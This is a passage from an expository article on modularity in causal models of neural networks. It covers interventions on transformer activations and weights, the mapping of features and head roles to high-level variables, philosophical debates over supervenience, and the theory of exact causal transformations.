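# Modularity in high-level causal models of neural networks

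## A neural network as a causal model

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations, which vary with the input. The constants in the arithmetic are its weights, which are set during training and then stay fixed. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from these internal steps. In many of its experiments, researchers change something inside the network while it runs and record what happens to the output.

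Causal models let researchers describe such experiments precisely. A network treated as a causal model is modular, meaning that changing one activation does not change the rules for computing the others. But researchers usually describe a network in terms of fewer, larger parts, such as a representation of a person's name or a component that copies words from earlier in the text. It is an open question whether they can change one of these parts without altering how the others work.

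### Equations, interventions and modularity

A causal model consists of a set of variables and, for each variable, an equation that gives its value from the values of others. That equation is the variable's mechanism. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, a theoretical treatment of causal models for interpretability, give an example with two variables. X is a digit from 0 to 9, and Y is either true or false:

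X = 0

Y = (X > 5)

Since X is 0, Y is false. An intervention replaces a mechanism from outside, usually with a fixed value. The notation do(X = 7) means replacing the equation X = 0 with X = 7 and solving again. Y is now true, but its mechanism is unchanged, because Y is still true exactly when X exceeds 5. The intervention do(Y = true) replaces the second equation with Y = true and leaves X at 0, a combination that the original equations never produce. Interventions that fix a value are called "hard", and those that substitute a new rule, such as Y = (X ≤ 5), are called "soft".

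Modularity is the property that intervening on one variable leaves the mechanisms of all others unchanged. It holds by definition within the formalism, because Geiger and colleagues define the intervened model as the original model with only the targeted equations replaced. But when the equations are meant to describe a real system, modularity is a claim that could be false. Suppose X is a dial and Y is a lamp, and the equations predict that the lamp is lit when the dial is at 7. If forcing the dial to 7 by hand loosens a spring, so that the lamp now lights only above 8, the lamp stays dark and modularity fails.

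Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, illustrate modularity with a garden hose. Turning it on wets the ground but does not change how rain wets the ground. They also report the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's objection that many real systems divide usefully into parts even though it may be physically impossible to intervene on one part alone.

Modularity matters because much experimental reasoning depends on it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes interventionism, the view that causal relationships are best understood in terms of what would change under manipulation. On this view, researchers learn about a mechanism by changing its parts one at a time. They learn little this way if every change to one part also changes the rules governing the others.

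### One transformer block in equations

Most current language models are transformers. They take in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each token position, the network keeps a vector of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. A layer, or block, has two parts. One part is a set of attention heads, which move information between positions. Each head gathers information from the residual streams at positions up to the current one and adds the result to the current stream (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). The other part is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. The numbers in the middle of the MLP are its neurons.

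The equations below follow those in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and, like them, leave out a normalisation step. They keep the token positions separate, as *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) does. Let x(t) be the residual stream at position t as it enters the block, let k index the heads, and let s range over the positions up to t.

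(1) αₖ(t, s) = softmax over s of [ Qₖx(t) · Kₖx(s) / √d ]

(2) aₖ(t) = Oₖ Σₛ αₖ(t, s) Vₖx(s)

(3) y(t) = x(t) + Σₖ aₖ(t)

(4) n(t) = σ(W₁y(t) + b₁)

(5) z(t) = y(t) + W₂n(t) + b₂

Equation 1 scores how relevant position s is to position t for head k. Here d is the length of the head's internal vectors, and the softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Equation 2 uses those numbers to mix information from the earlier positions, and equation 3 adds the heads' outputs to the stream. Equation 4 gives the neurons, where σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Equation 5 adds the MLP's output, and the result, z(t), becomes the next block's x(t). Q, K, V, O, W and the two b's are weights, and the quantities on the left-hand sides are activations.

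These equations already form a causal model. Each left-hand side is a variable, each right-hand side is its mechanism, and the input text comes from outside the model. Asiaee (2026) treats trained networks this way in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, and cautions that doing so only gives interventions on a deterministic computation a definite meaning. It does not imply that the network has recovered the causes of anything in the world.

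### Setting one activation

Take neuron j at position 5 and apply do(nⱼ(5) = 0). The effects run through the equations in order.

1. Equations 1 to 3 of this block do not mention n. The attention weights, the heads' outputs and y keep their equations and their values.
2. In equation 4, one entry of one vector loses its rule and gets the constant 0. The other neurons at position 5 have their own rows of W₁ and still use them. Neuron j at position 6 still uses row j.
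3. Equation 5 is the same formula with a different argument. The stream z(5) loses the old value of nⱼ(5) times column j of W₂.
4. The next block receives the altered z(5). Its heads may compute quite different attention weights at position 5 and afterwards, and they compute them by equation 1 with the same Q and K. The same goes for every later block up to the output.

Editing an activation does not change the weights or fixed functions that make up the network's equations. The edit can affect another variable only through that variable's arguments. Downstream values may therefore change greatly even though only one mechanism in the network has changed.

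Two details in this argument cause problems later, one of them in step 4. Suppose a head in the next block put nearly all its attention on position 2 before the edit and puts it on position 5 afterward. In the equations, this is a change in the value of α, which is an activation like any other. But a researcher who had described the head by the rule "copies from position 2" would have to report that the edit broke the rule.

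Modularity also depends on which variables the model includes. If a later quantity is u = 2n₁ + 3n₂ + 1, clamping n₂ at 4 leaves the equation for u unchanged. But Asiaee proves that one can always delete a clamped neuron and add its contribution to the constant of the next layer, which here gives u = 2n₁ + 13 and the same values of u. Someone whose model never included n₂ would conclude that the intervention had changed the mechanism of u. Modularity holds for the complete set of variables, but a high-level description omits almost all of them, and an intervention on an omitted variable looks like a change in the mechanism of one that was kept.

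### How little low-level modularity shows

None of the four steps used the values of the weights, so the argument also holds for a network with random weights. Low-level modularity therefore cannot be evidence that training has organised the network. According to *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), single-neuron interventions reveal a causal link to all downstream neurons, which merely reproduces the network's architecture. Geiger and colleagues similarly remark that, in an obvious sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts.

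The contrast with other sciences is sharp. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) traces the idea of modularity back to economics, where Trygve Haavelmo assumed that changing one equation of a system leaves the others invariant, and where Herbert Simon is credited with making invariance the mark of the true causal order. An economist who finds such an equation has found something out. In a network the software guarantees the invariance before anyone looks. (The sizes of the effects are another matter. Which edits move the output, and by how much, does depend on what training has done.)

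The guarantee also holds for almost any choice of variables. Substituting equations 1 to 4 into equation 5 gives a coarser causal model that contains only the residual stream, with one large function F that computes z from x. This model is just as modular, but the same physical edit has a different causal description in it. Zeroing a head's output sets a variable in the detailed model. The coarse model has no such variable, so the edit changes the mechanism F instead, which makes it a soft intervention.

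*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) classifies the usual experimental operations as interventions. Setting a neuron to zero is a hard intervention, and replacing the computation of a group of units with a simpler formula is a soft one. Patching replaces an internal value during one run with the value from another run.

A network's variables can also be redefined without changing the level of detail. Geiger and colleagues prove that any one-to-one recoding of a model's variables yields another causal model, in which hard interventions correspond to well-behaved edits of the original. For example, rotating the coordinates of the residual stream produces new variables, each with its own equation. The mathematics of intervention therefore gives no reason to prefer neurons as variables, and neither does the evidence about what networks represent. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*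 (2025) observes that neurons, parameters and attention heads often fail to map cleanly onto functionally meaningful roles, and calls how to decompose a network a core open problem.

### Editing weights instead of activations

Researchers edit weights as well as activations, and a weight edit changes more mechanisms and lasts longer. The earlier activation edit, do(nⱼ(5) = 0), changed one mechanism for one run. The network uses the same matrix W₁ at every position t, so changing row j of W₁ changes the mechanisms of nⱼ(1), nⱼ(2) and so on to the end of the text. In a text of 1,000 tokens, that is 1,000 mechanisms, and the change remains in place for later texts.

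This makes a weight edit a poor test of whether one variable can change alone, but it is not a failure of modularity, since nobody intervened on a single variable. The difference between the two operations also shows when one is converted into the other. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) proves that updates to a transformer's vectors and matrices can replicate the effect of a prompt, but those updates differ from token to token, so a lasting weight edit requires aggregating them into one update for all tokens.

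In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) work out how closely shifting activations can match changing weights in the kind of MLP used in most recent language models. For very small changes, shifting the activations that enter the MLP produces terms of the same form as changing its weights, except that the weight change also produces the change in the output matrix multiplied by the MLP's hidden activations. Shifting the activations after the MLP can supply a counterpart to this extra term.

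For larger changes, changing a weight and rescaling an activation can have entirely different effects. For example, a block with a one-dimensional stream might output x + F(x), where F replaces negative numbers with zero. Changing the output weight of F gives x + αF(x), while rescaling the activation after the block gives β(x + F(x)). When x is negative, F(x) is 0, so changing α has no effect, but changing β still changes the output.

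Adila and colleagues trained activation edits on real models and came, on average, within 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of the accuracy of retraining all the weights. These edits are functions of the activation rather than fixed values, so in causal terms they are soft interventions. Two edits can evidently produce nearly the same behaviour while changing different equations, so it is risky to infer what an edit did from the output alone.

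### Independent mechanisms in a stronger sense

The principle of independent causal mechanisms in causal machine learning is similar to modularity but stronger. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* states that the modules that generate a system's variables "do not inform or influence each other". The condition that they do not influence each other is modularity as defined above, and the principle adds that knowing one mechanism does not help in working out another.

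For example, Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude, but the physical process that makes high places cold should be much the same in both, and the distribution of altitudes in one country gives no information about that process. Formally, two mechanisms, each written as a string of bits, are independent if compressing them together saves no space over compressing them separately.

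Lange and Kording argue for treating the influence and information conditions as separate principles. In a transformer, one can hold while the other fails. Intervening on neuron j at position 5 doesn't change the equation for neuron j at position 6, or vice versa, so the influence condition holds perfectly. But the information condition fails about as badly as it can, because both equations use the same row of W₁. Anyone who knows one equation knows the other, and compressing them together takes about half the space of compressing them separately.

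One could reply that this is a single mechanism in two places, so the repetition across positions is harmless. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, favour this way of counting. They want generic rules with one set of parameters that apply to many instances, as one law of motion applies to every ball.

The repair does not help with weights in different layers, because training adjusts all of them together. For example, in a network whose σ replaces negative numbers with zero, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's function unchanged, a fact Asiaee uses for another purpose. But combining the incoming weights and bias from the rescaled copy with the outgoing weights from the original makes the neuron's contribution 100 times too large. Each set of weights works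 correctly only with a matching version of the other. This does not prove that the two sets share information in the compression sense, but it removes any reason to presume that they do not.

Goyal and Bengio describe a practical benefit that depends on the stronger condition. When one mechanism changes, only its own parameters should need retuning. Ordinary training does not guarantee this. *Can Large Language Models Learn Independent Causal Mechanisms?* (2024) describes a language model with separate modules for separate domains and one shared module that is always active. The domain modules are still causally connected through the shared module during training, so the design penalizes mutual information between the modules' internal states to weaken that connection.

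However, the penalty acts on activations, and *Towards Causal Representation Learning* warns that statistical dependence between variables differs from dependence between mechanisms. The architecture therefore does not provide full independence of mechanisms, and adding it is not easy. The influence condition is the relevant one for whether high-level variables can change one at a time.

### Features, head roles and the two maps

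Interpretability researchers mostly care about two kinds of variables, features and head roles. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of activations. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation predict the presence of the concept it represents, and that the feature causally affect behaviour involving that concept. A head role is the job that researchers attribute to an attention head, such as copying a name to the output. It summarises equations 1 and 2 for that head over some range of inputs, including the attention weights the head tends to compute on those inputs.

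An experiment by Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, shows what modularity among such variables would look like. They gave a small language model a word problem in which Mike writes a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week, and asked how many pages he writes in a year. The model answered 624. They then swapped the feature for "Mike" inside the network for a feature that stands for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman instead, and still arrived at 624. (They had first retrained the model so that its features would interfere less with one another. Without such measures, they note, changing one feature often alters the influence of others.)

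Two causal models can describe the experiment. The low-level model is the network itself, with a variable for every activation. The high-level model might have only a name N taken from the question, a number of pages P, and an answer that combines the two. P is the product of the numbers in the question and the 52 weeks in a year (3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624). N does not appear in the equation for P, so the model predicts that do(N = Aquaman) leaves P at 624.

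Two maps connect the models. The abstraction map τ takes a complete state of the network, including all its activations, and returns a state of the high-level model, such as N = Mike and P = 624. The intervention map ω takes an edit to the network and returns the corresponding high-level intervention. Here it would map the feature swap to do(N = Aquaman). If the maps are right, editing the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the high-level model.

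Researchers have to propose both maps, and ω is easy to get wrong. Steering means adding a vector to the activations to push the output in some direction. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) asked whether this puts the network into the state it would normally use to produce that output.

Replacing the activation at a single layer with its natural target value gave less than 2 per cent of the gain from patching all the remaining layers. The steering vectors that worked were 77 times as large as the median natural change in one model and 26 times in another. An output about Aquaman is therefore weak evidence that an edit has performed do(N = Aquaman). Shih and colleagues propose counting an edit as a change of state only when later computation uses the edited value in a way that fits what that state means.

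Swapping one name for another changes many activations, but every activation that the researcher did not set still obeys its own equation. The high-level equation for P is not guaranteed to hold, because it summarizes what thousands of activations do together and leaves out most of the conditions under which they do it. The question of high-level modularity is whether such summaries still hold after an intervention on another feature or head role.

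## What modularity can mean for high-level variables

Any set of equations is modular on paper, by the definition of an intervention. In the high-level model of the word problem about Mike, the equation for the number of pages P would stay the same under do(N = Aquaman) even if the model were nonsense. The encyclopedia entry *Causation and Manipulability* gives a starker example, in which X is 0 for a kitten and 1 for a lizard, Y is 0 for warm-blooded and 1 for cold-blooded, and Y = X. Setting X to 1 makes the animal cold-blooded, although nobody has a coherent idea of what turning a kitten into a lizard would involve.

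Modularity becomes a claim about the network only when one set of equations has to predict the results of many interventions. If the Aquaman swap had made the network answer 312 instead of 624, a researcher could have written a second high-level model in which P is 312, and that model would be modular too. If researchers could write a new model for every experiment, no result could count against modularity. So the researcher has to fix the equations in advance and state which interventions they cover.

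### Four conditions

Even with the equations fixed, "the variables can change one at a time" could refer to at least four distinct conditions, since a network can meet some of them and fail others.

1. Fixed equations: after an intervention on one variable, the equations of the others still predict their values.
2. Separate setting: a researcher can give each variable any of its values while giving the others any of theirs.
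3. Definite effects: setting a variable to a value has the same effect whichever realiser the researcher uses, a realiser being any low-level state that τ sends to that value.
4. Separate parts: each high-level mechanism has its own part of the network, so that a researcher can edit it alone.

The first condition can fail by itself in a network that takes a positive number x and computes two neurons, n₁ = x and n₂ = σ(3x − n₁), where σ replaces negative numbers with zero. On every ordinary run, n₂ equals 2x, so someone who has only watched the network might propose the high-level equations A = x and B = 2x, with A standing for n₁ and B for n₂. If x = 1 and we set n₁ to 0, n₂ rises to 3, but the equation for B still predicts 2.

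The other three conditions hold here. The researcher can set the two neurons separately, each value of A or B has just one realiser, and each neuron has its own weights. The proposed equation failed because it left out B's dependence on A. The equation B = σ(3x − A) is correct both before and after the intervention. Ordinary runs fit both equations equally well, so observing more of them would not have revealed the mistake.

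A different network separates the second condition from the third. Two neurons feed two outputs, y = n₁ + n₂ and z = 2n₁ + n₂, and the researcher introduces a high-level variable S, which is simply the sum n₁ + n₂. There are many ways to set S to 5:

| n₁ | n₂ | S | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Setting S has a definite effect on y but not on z, so no equation for z in terms of S alone can be right for all three rows. A theorem connects definite effects with fixed equations more generally. If the model contains only S, y and z, each variable can be set separately, since the researcher can overwrite either output directly. This fails if the model also includes n₁ and n₂, because S cannot be 5 while both neurons are at 1.

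Restricting the interventions can make the effect of S on z definite. If every edit keeps n₁ equal to n₂, then z = 1.5S always holds. This is legitimate as long as the restriction is part of the claim.

In *Downward Causation and Levels*, the philosopher James Woodward requires higher-level causes to have definite effects. Many arrangements of molecules realise the same gas temperature, and temperature counts as a cause of some outcome only if all or nearly all of those arrangements would have the same effect on that outcome. Whether a variable meets this requirement therefore depends on the outcome. Temperature and the other large-scale variables explain a gas's pressure well, but explaining its specific heat requires quantum mechanics. Similarly, S is a good variable for studying y but a bad one for studying z.

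Woodward also allows weaker versions, for instance that the effect be uniform across the realisers most likely to occur. This is reasonable for a gas, where the arrangement arises naturally, but in a network the researcher chooses the realiser and may choose a state that the network would rarely or never reach by itself. The oversized steering vectors in Shih and colleagues' experiments illustrate this risk. A feature might have definite effects across its natural realisers and quite different ones under the edits that people use to study it.

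Separate parts, a condition that also has a formal version, concerns the rules for computing values. Let a neuron h = σ(x₁ + x₂) feed two others, n₁ = h + x₁ and n₂ = h + x₂, and let the high-level variables be A = n₁ and B = n₂. With inputs 1 and 2, h is 3, A is 4 and B is 5. Setting A to 0 leaves B at 5, and the first three conditions all hold. But suppose the researcher wants a new rule for A that ignores x₂, and gets it by changing h to σ(x₁). A duly becomes 2, and B drops from 5 to 3. The two rules run through the same neuron, so rewriting one of them there rewrites the other. (Someone could splice in a second copy of h for A's use, but then the edit has changed the network's parts as well as its rules.)

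Cartwright, in *Modularity*, considers a related requirement, that each effect have its own cause that can move it to any value in its range. A single neuron comes close to meeting this. No other neuron uses its bias, and a large enough change to the bias can produce any value that σ can produce, although the change applies at every token position at once. A high-level variable isn't guaranteed a cause of this kind, so the researcher has to construct one from edits to neurons.

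### Variables that consist of other variables

Like the sum S, a feature that is a direction in activation space cannot be in a modular causal graph with all its neurons. Suppose f = 0.6n₁ + 0.8n₂, with n₁ = 5 and n₂ = 0, so that f = 3. By the definition of f, no intervention can raise it to 4 without changing at least one of the neurons.

f depends on these neurons constitutively. When they are at 5 and 0, f being 3 consists in their having those values and is not a later effect of them. Causal dependence holds between distinct variables. A neuron in an early layer can affect f causally through the equations in between, and a researcher can break that connection by clamping n₁ and n₂.

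Woodward proposes independent fixability as a test for whether variables are distinct enough to stand in causal relations. A set of variables passes if interventions could set each one to any of its values while other interventions set the rest to any of theirs. This is the condition of separate setting, with "could" ruling out only combinations that logic, mathematics or the meanings of the variables forbid. Combinations that only causal laws exclude are still allowed. For example, "saying hello" and "saying hello loudly" fail the test, because nobody can do the second without the first.

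Woodward argues that a whole can affect its own parts, so a simpler test that rules out such effects would be wrong. Woodward's example is the standard model of the nerve impulse, due to Hodgkin and Huxley, in which the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane affects how well the membrane's ion channels conduct. The channels are parts of the membrane, but their conductances are not parts of its voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley used a device called a voltage clamp to hold the voltage at a chosen level, whatever the channels were doing. Biologists can also alter the channels while the clamp holds the voltage steady.

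In a transformer, too, the formula for a sum does not show whether it expresses a cause or a definition. That depends on what the network computes and uses. The residual stream y(t) is the sum of x(t) and the outputs of the attention heads, and f is a weighted sum of neurons. The network computes y(t) as a separate step and uses the result in later steps, so a researcher can overwrite y(t) without changing the head outputs in the sum. No step computes f. A researcher could add code that computes f from the neurons and then overwrite its output, but this would not affect the network, which never uses that output.

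The word "feature" adds to the confusion. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* points out that researchers use it both for something inside the network, such as a direction, and for the property of the input that it represents. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. Mike's appearance in the text causes certain neurons to become active, and the direction for "Mike" consists of that activity. A diagram with an arrow between "Mike" and the neurons could therefore be right if "Mike" refers to the content, but is wrong if it refers to the vehicle.

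### What an experiment has to hold fixed

Philosophers of mind have debated a similar problem for decades. One property supervenes on others if it cannot change unless they do. Many philosophers hold that mental states supervene on brain states. Features supervene on activations, because τ computes features from activations.

Baetu's *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice* describes Michael Baumgartner's challenge to Woodward's theory of causation. To find out whether a mental state has any effects, an experimenter should change it and hold the other relevant variables fixed. But one of those variables is the brain state that realises the mental state, and it cannot be held fixed while the mental state changes. If the experimenter lets both change, they seem unable to tell which one produced the result. Applied to features and the neurons that realise them,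 the argument implies that editing a feature could not show that it has any effects.

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that such arguments rest on a mistake about what an experimenter should hold fixed. His best illustration, which Baetu recounts, concerns cholesterol. High-density cholesterol lowers the risk of heart disease, low-density cholesterol raises it, and total cholesterol is the sum of the two. An experimenter who had to hold both the total and the high-density kind fixed could never change the low-density kind, and would have to conclude that it has no effect on the heart. Low-density cholesterol does have an effect, so the requirement to hold both fixed must be wrong.

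Woodward considers two remedies. The first is to reject any graph whose variables fail independent fixability. The second is to revise the definition of an intervention so that its controls no longer apply to variables connected by definition or supervenience. Under the revised definition, an edit can change the neurons that make up a feature and still be an intervention on the feature.

Baetu finds this unacceptable. He argues that a confounded experiment stays confounded no matter what people decide is legitimate to control for, and that scientists rarely have independent evidence that one thing supervenes on another. He also doubts the "total cholesterol" example. If the term is just a name for a sum, it gives us no information about the body. If the equation is instead a claim about how the body carries cholesterol, it needs testing like any other claim.

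The complaint about missing evidence has little force for networks, because researchers wrote the definition of f and so know that it depends on its neurons. His point about names for sums applies fully. Anyone can define S = n₁ + n₂, but the definition does not show that the network uses S. Woodward's exemption permits an edit to S to change the neurons, but the resulting change in z counts as an effect of S only if S has definite effects, and here z changes by different amounts for different realisers.

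Leaving the neurons out of the model may not be enough either. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, grant that a mental state M and its physical base P must not appear in the same set of variables, and construct an exclusion argument that still goes through:

1. Suppose M causes some effect E. Then some set of independently fixable variables contains M and E, and not P.
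2. Replacing M with P gives another acceptable set, in which P causes E.
3. Any intervention that changes M also changes P.
4. So the intervention changes a second cause of E, one that does not act by way of M. Their definition forbids this, so it was never a proper intervention on M.

Their own solution is to loosen supervenience, so that the physical state makes the mental state probable without determining it. This does not help with a neural network, because as long as τ is a function, the activations fully determine the value of every feature. Calling features causes therefore requires Woodward's exemption or something close to it. Interpretability researchers rely on it, usually without saying so, whenever they edit a feature by editing activations.

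### A separate model for each level

The exemption can look like special pleading. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, reach a similar result in a more natural way, by questioning why the two kinds of variable should share a model in the first place. Their subject is racial discrimination. In a well-known experiment, researchers sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names, and those with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks. It seems obvious that the experiment found an effect of race. The following argument implies that no causal model can say so:

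1. A person suffers direct racial discrimination only if others treat her worse and her race causes this.
2. Race is a cause in a causal model only if its effects are modular.
3. Race is a social construction, so its effects violate modularity.
4. Therefore causal models cannot represent racial discrimination.

Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann developed the objection behind the third premise. A name like Jamal is part of what makes up race as a social category, so an experimenter cannot set the name and race separately. Yet a model of the experiment seems to need both the name, which the researchers changed, and race, which they drew a conclusion about.

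Mossé and colleagues agree that race and its constituents are inseparable, but they reject an unstated premise of the argument, that all the relevant variables must go into a single causal model at a single level of abstraction. They call this the single-level assumption. The second premise requires modularity among the variables of one model, and the third describes a relation between race and the things that constitute it. Without the single-level assumption, race and its constituents need not be in the same model, so the conclusion does not follow.

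They explain the alternative with a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. One can say that the bird pecks at an object because it is crimson or because it is red. A model with variables for both shade and colour is non-modular, because nobody can turn a red object blue and keep it crimson. So they use a low-level model in which the shade causes the pecking and a high-level model in which the colour does. Within each model, an experimenter can set the variables separately, by painting the object or by using a treat to change whether the bird pecks.

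The abstraction map now captures the relation between crimson and red by sending crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. A correct map requires that changing crimson to cyan have the same effect on the pecking as changing red to blue, and it does. That shade and colour cannot be separated is not a problem here, because the map would be wrong if a change of shade from crimson to cyan did not count as a change of colour.

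The same approach works for networks if neurons go in the low-level model and features go in the high-level model. The fact that a feature f cannot change while its neurons stay fixed is then no longer an objection to either model. However, separating the models only resolves failures of modularity between levels. If changing one feature disturbs another because they share neurons, the failure remains, because both features belong to the same high-level model.

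It also does not supply definite effects. Suppose the trainer had rewarded the bird only for pecking at scarlet. The two models and the map between them could be the same as before, but turning a blue object red would now make the bird peck or not, depending on the shade of red. Mossé and colleagues recognise this difficulty in the case of race. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé and changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university, may both count as changing race, and they may well have different effects on callbacks. If they do, someone has to decide how to combine them into a single effect of race, and that decision is partly moral.

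Kohler-Hausmann also worries that an intervention might change what constitutes race. If employers received enough résumés from people named Jamal, their beliefs about how common the name is among Black people could change, and so could what the name conveys to them. Mossé and colleagues answer that an abstraction map can depend on the state of the low-level system. For example, virtual memory in a computer is an abstraction of physical memory, even though the physical locations it corresponds to depend on how the physical memory is arranged. They add that researchers can usually ignore such shifts in small experiments.

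The reply is sound, provided that the map depends on the low-level state by a rule stated in advance. If researchers instead adjust the map after each experiment, it makes no predictions, just as a new set of equations for every experiment would make none. This danger is greater in a network than in a job market, because retraining or a large edit to the weights could change which direction represents a feature. Researchers would then need some way to find the new direction other than choosing whichever one makes the old equations hold.

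## Exact transformations and commuting interventions

After fixing the high-level equations and the abstraction map τ, a researcher still has to test whether they agree with the network under intervention. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) gave a definition of agreement that several later definitions build on.

### The commuting equation

Each model comes with a list of allowed interventions. The low-level model also has a source of randomness, which for a network would be the choice of input text. Each allowed edit i therefore produces a distribution of network states, and applying τ to those states produces a distribution of high-level states. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level model if there is an intervention map ω such that, for every allowed edit i,

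distribution of τ(X) under do(i) = distribution of Y under do(ω(i))

We can edit the low-level network and then translate its state into a state of the high-level model, or translate first and then make the corresponding edit in the high-level model. If both orders give the same high-level state, the edit commutes with the translation.

The map ω also has to be surjective, so every allowed high-level intervention is the translation of at least one edit. Otherwise a high-level model could include do(N = Aquaman) even if no edit to the network performed it. Finally, ω has to preserve a certain order among interventions. This requirement is less obvious, and Rubenstein and colleagues regard it as one of their core ideas.

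The definition implies two of the four conditions from the previous section, at least for distributions. It implies fixed equations because a single set of high-level equations has to match the network under every allowed edit. It implies definite effects because, if ω translates two edits as the same high-level intervention, the right-hand side is the same for both, so the left-hand side must be too. The definition does not require separate setting, because the list of allowed interventions can be short, and it does not mention separate parts.

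Exact transformations can also be chained. If a model of features is an exact transformation of the network, and a coarser model is an exact transformation of the model of features, then the coarser model is an exact transformation of the network.

### Adding one intervention to another

Intervention i comes before intervention j in the order if j fixes every variable that i fixes, at the same values, and possibly fixes others. For example, do(X₁ = 0) comes before do(X₁ = 0, X₂ = 0), but not before do(X₁ = 1, X₂ = 0). The map ω preserves order if ω(i) comes before ω(j) whenever i comes before j.

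Rubenstein and colleagues use this to prove a theorem about successive interventions. Suppose a researcher performs edit i and then adds whatever else edit j contains. The high-level model correctly predicts the result of each stage, and ω(j) likewise only adds to ω(i). This matters for changing variables one at a time, because a researcher who sets the name N and then the number of pages P needs N to stay set.

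Two of their examples show what can go wrong without order preservation. In both, X₃ = X₁ + X₂ + noise, and τ keeps only X₃ and the sum X₁ + X₂, which becomes the high-level variable Y₁.

In one example, X₁ is random and X₂ always equals −X₁. In the high-level model, Y₁ has the same distribution as X₁. If X₁ is 3 and there is no intervention, X₂ is −3 and their sum is 0. Setting X₂ to 0 makes the sum 3. The commuting equation holds if ω translates "no intervention" as do(Y₁ = 0) and do(X₂ = 0) as "no intervention". But this is absurd as a description of a single system, because it represents an untouched system as one under intervention.

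Requiring ω to translate "no intervention" as "no intervention" is not enough, as the other example shows. There, X₁ is always 1 and X₂ is random. Setting X₂ to 0 makes the sum 1, so ω translates it as do(Y₁ = 1). Setting both to 0 makes the sum 0, so ω translates that as do(Y₁ = 0). Each translation is accurate by itself. But the second intervention on X₁ and X₂ only adds to the first, since X₂ stays at 0, while do(Y₁ = 0) has to replace do(Y₁ = 1).

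Order among the edits must imply order among their translations, but the converse need not hold. If it had to, no two edits could have the same translation, and the high-level model could hardly be simpler than the network.

### Averages of neurons

The averaging theorem in the same work shows how strictly an exact transformation can constrain a network's weights. Suppose a group W of n activations (not a weight matrix here) feeds a group Z of m activations, with Z = AW + noise for some matrix A. The high-level model contains only the group means, W̄ and Z̄. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that averaging is an exact transformation if every column of A has the same sum, a.

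Each column of A holds the weights from one activation in W to all the activations in Z. So the condition is that every activation in W has the same total effect on Z. Shifting activity from one member of W to another leaves W̄ unchanged, and under this condition it leaves Z̄ unchanged too. The high-level equation is

Z̄ = (an/m) W̄ + noise

The 2017 paper gives the slope as a/m, but it should include a factor of n because the sum of W is n times its mean. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives the slope as an/m.

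Here are two settings of W with the same mean, under two different matrices and without noise:

| W | W̄ | Z if A = [[1, 2], [2, 1]] | Z̄ | Z if A = [[1, 2], [2, 2]] | Z̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 2 | (7, 5) | 6 | (7, 8) | 7.5 |
| (4, 0) | 2 | (4, 8) | 6 | (4, 8) | 6 |

Both columns of [[1, 2], [2, 1]] sum to 3, so the slope is 3 × 2 / 2 = 3, and a W̄ of 2 gives a Z̄ of 6 in both rows. The columns of [[1, 2], [2, 2]] sum to 3 and 4, so the same W̄ gives a Z̄ of 7.5 in one row and 6 in the other, and no single equation for Z̄ in terms of W̄ can be correct. Rubenstein and colleagues explain the problem with total cholesterol in the same way.

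Even with equal column sums, the high-level intervention determines only the mean of Z. The first entry of Z is 7 in one row and 4 in the other, so a later neuron that reads only that entry would respond differently to two settings that count as the same high-level intervention. The theorem also does not cover the nonlinear function σ, and trained weights would have exactly equal column sums only by chance. Rubenstein and colleagues suggest relaxing the definition to require only approximately equal distributions, which seems unavoidable for real networks.

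### Why only whole groups

The averaging theorem allows interventions on all of W, all of Z, both, or neither, but not an intervention that sets only the first entry of W to 4. The other entry would still vary with the input, so W̄ would vary too, whereas a high-level intervention on W̄ holds it at one value. ω also could not map the edit to "no intervention", because the edit changes the distribution of W̄.

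Beckers and Halpern give a more familiar case, in which 99 voters are split into three groups of 33 and the high-level model has a variable for the number of votes in favour from each group. If someone forces voter 3 to vote in favour, that group's total can be anything from 1 to 33. Fixing the total would allow only one value, and not intervening on it would allow all 34 values from 0 to 33, so neither translates the edit.

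Rubenstein and colleagues warn that their examples would stop being exact if more low-level interventions were allowed. So if a high-level variable is an average over many neurons, the high-level model does not cover the common interpretability experiment of zeroing one of them, and a surprising result from that experiment is not evidence against the model.

### Too many exact transformations

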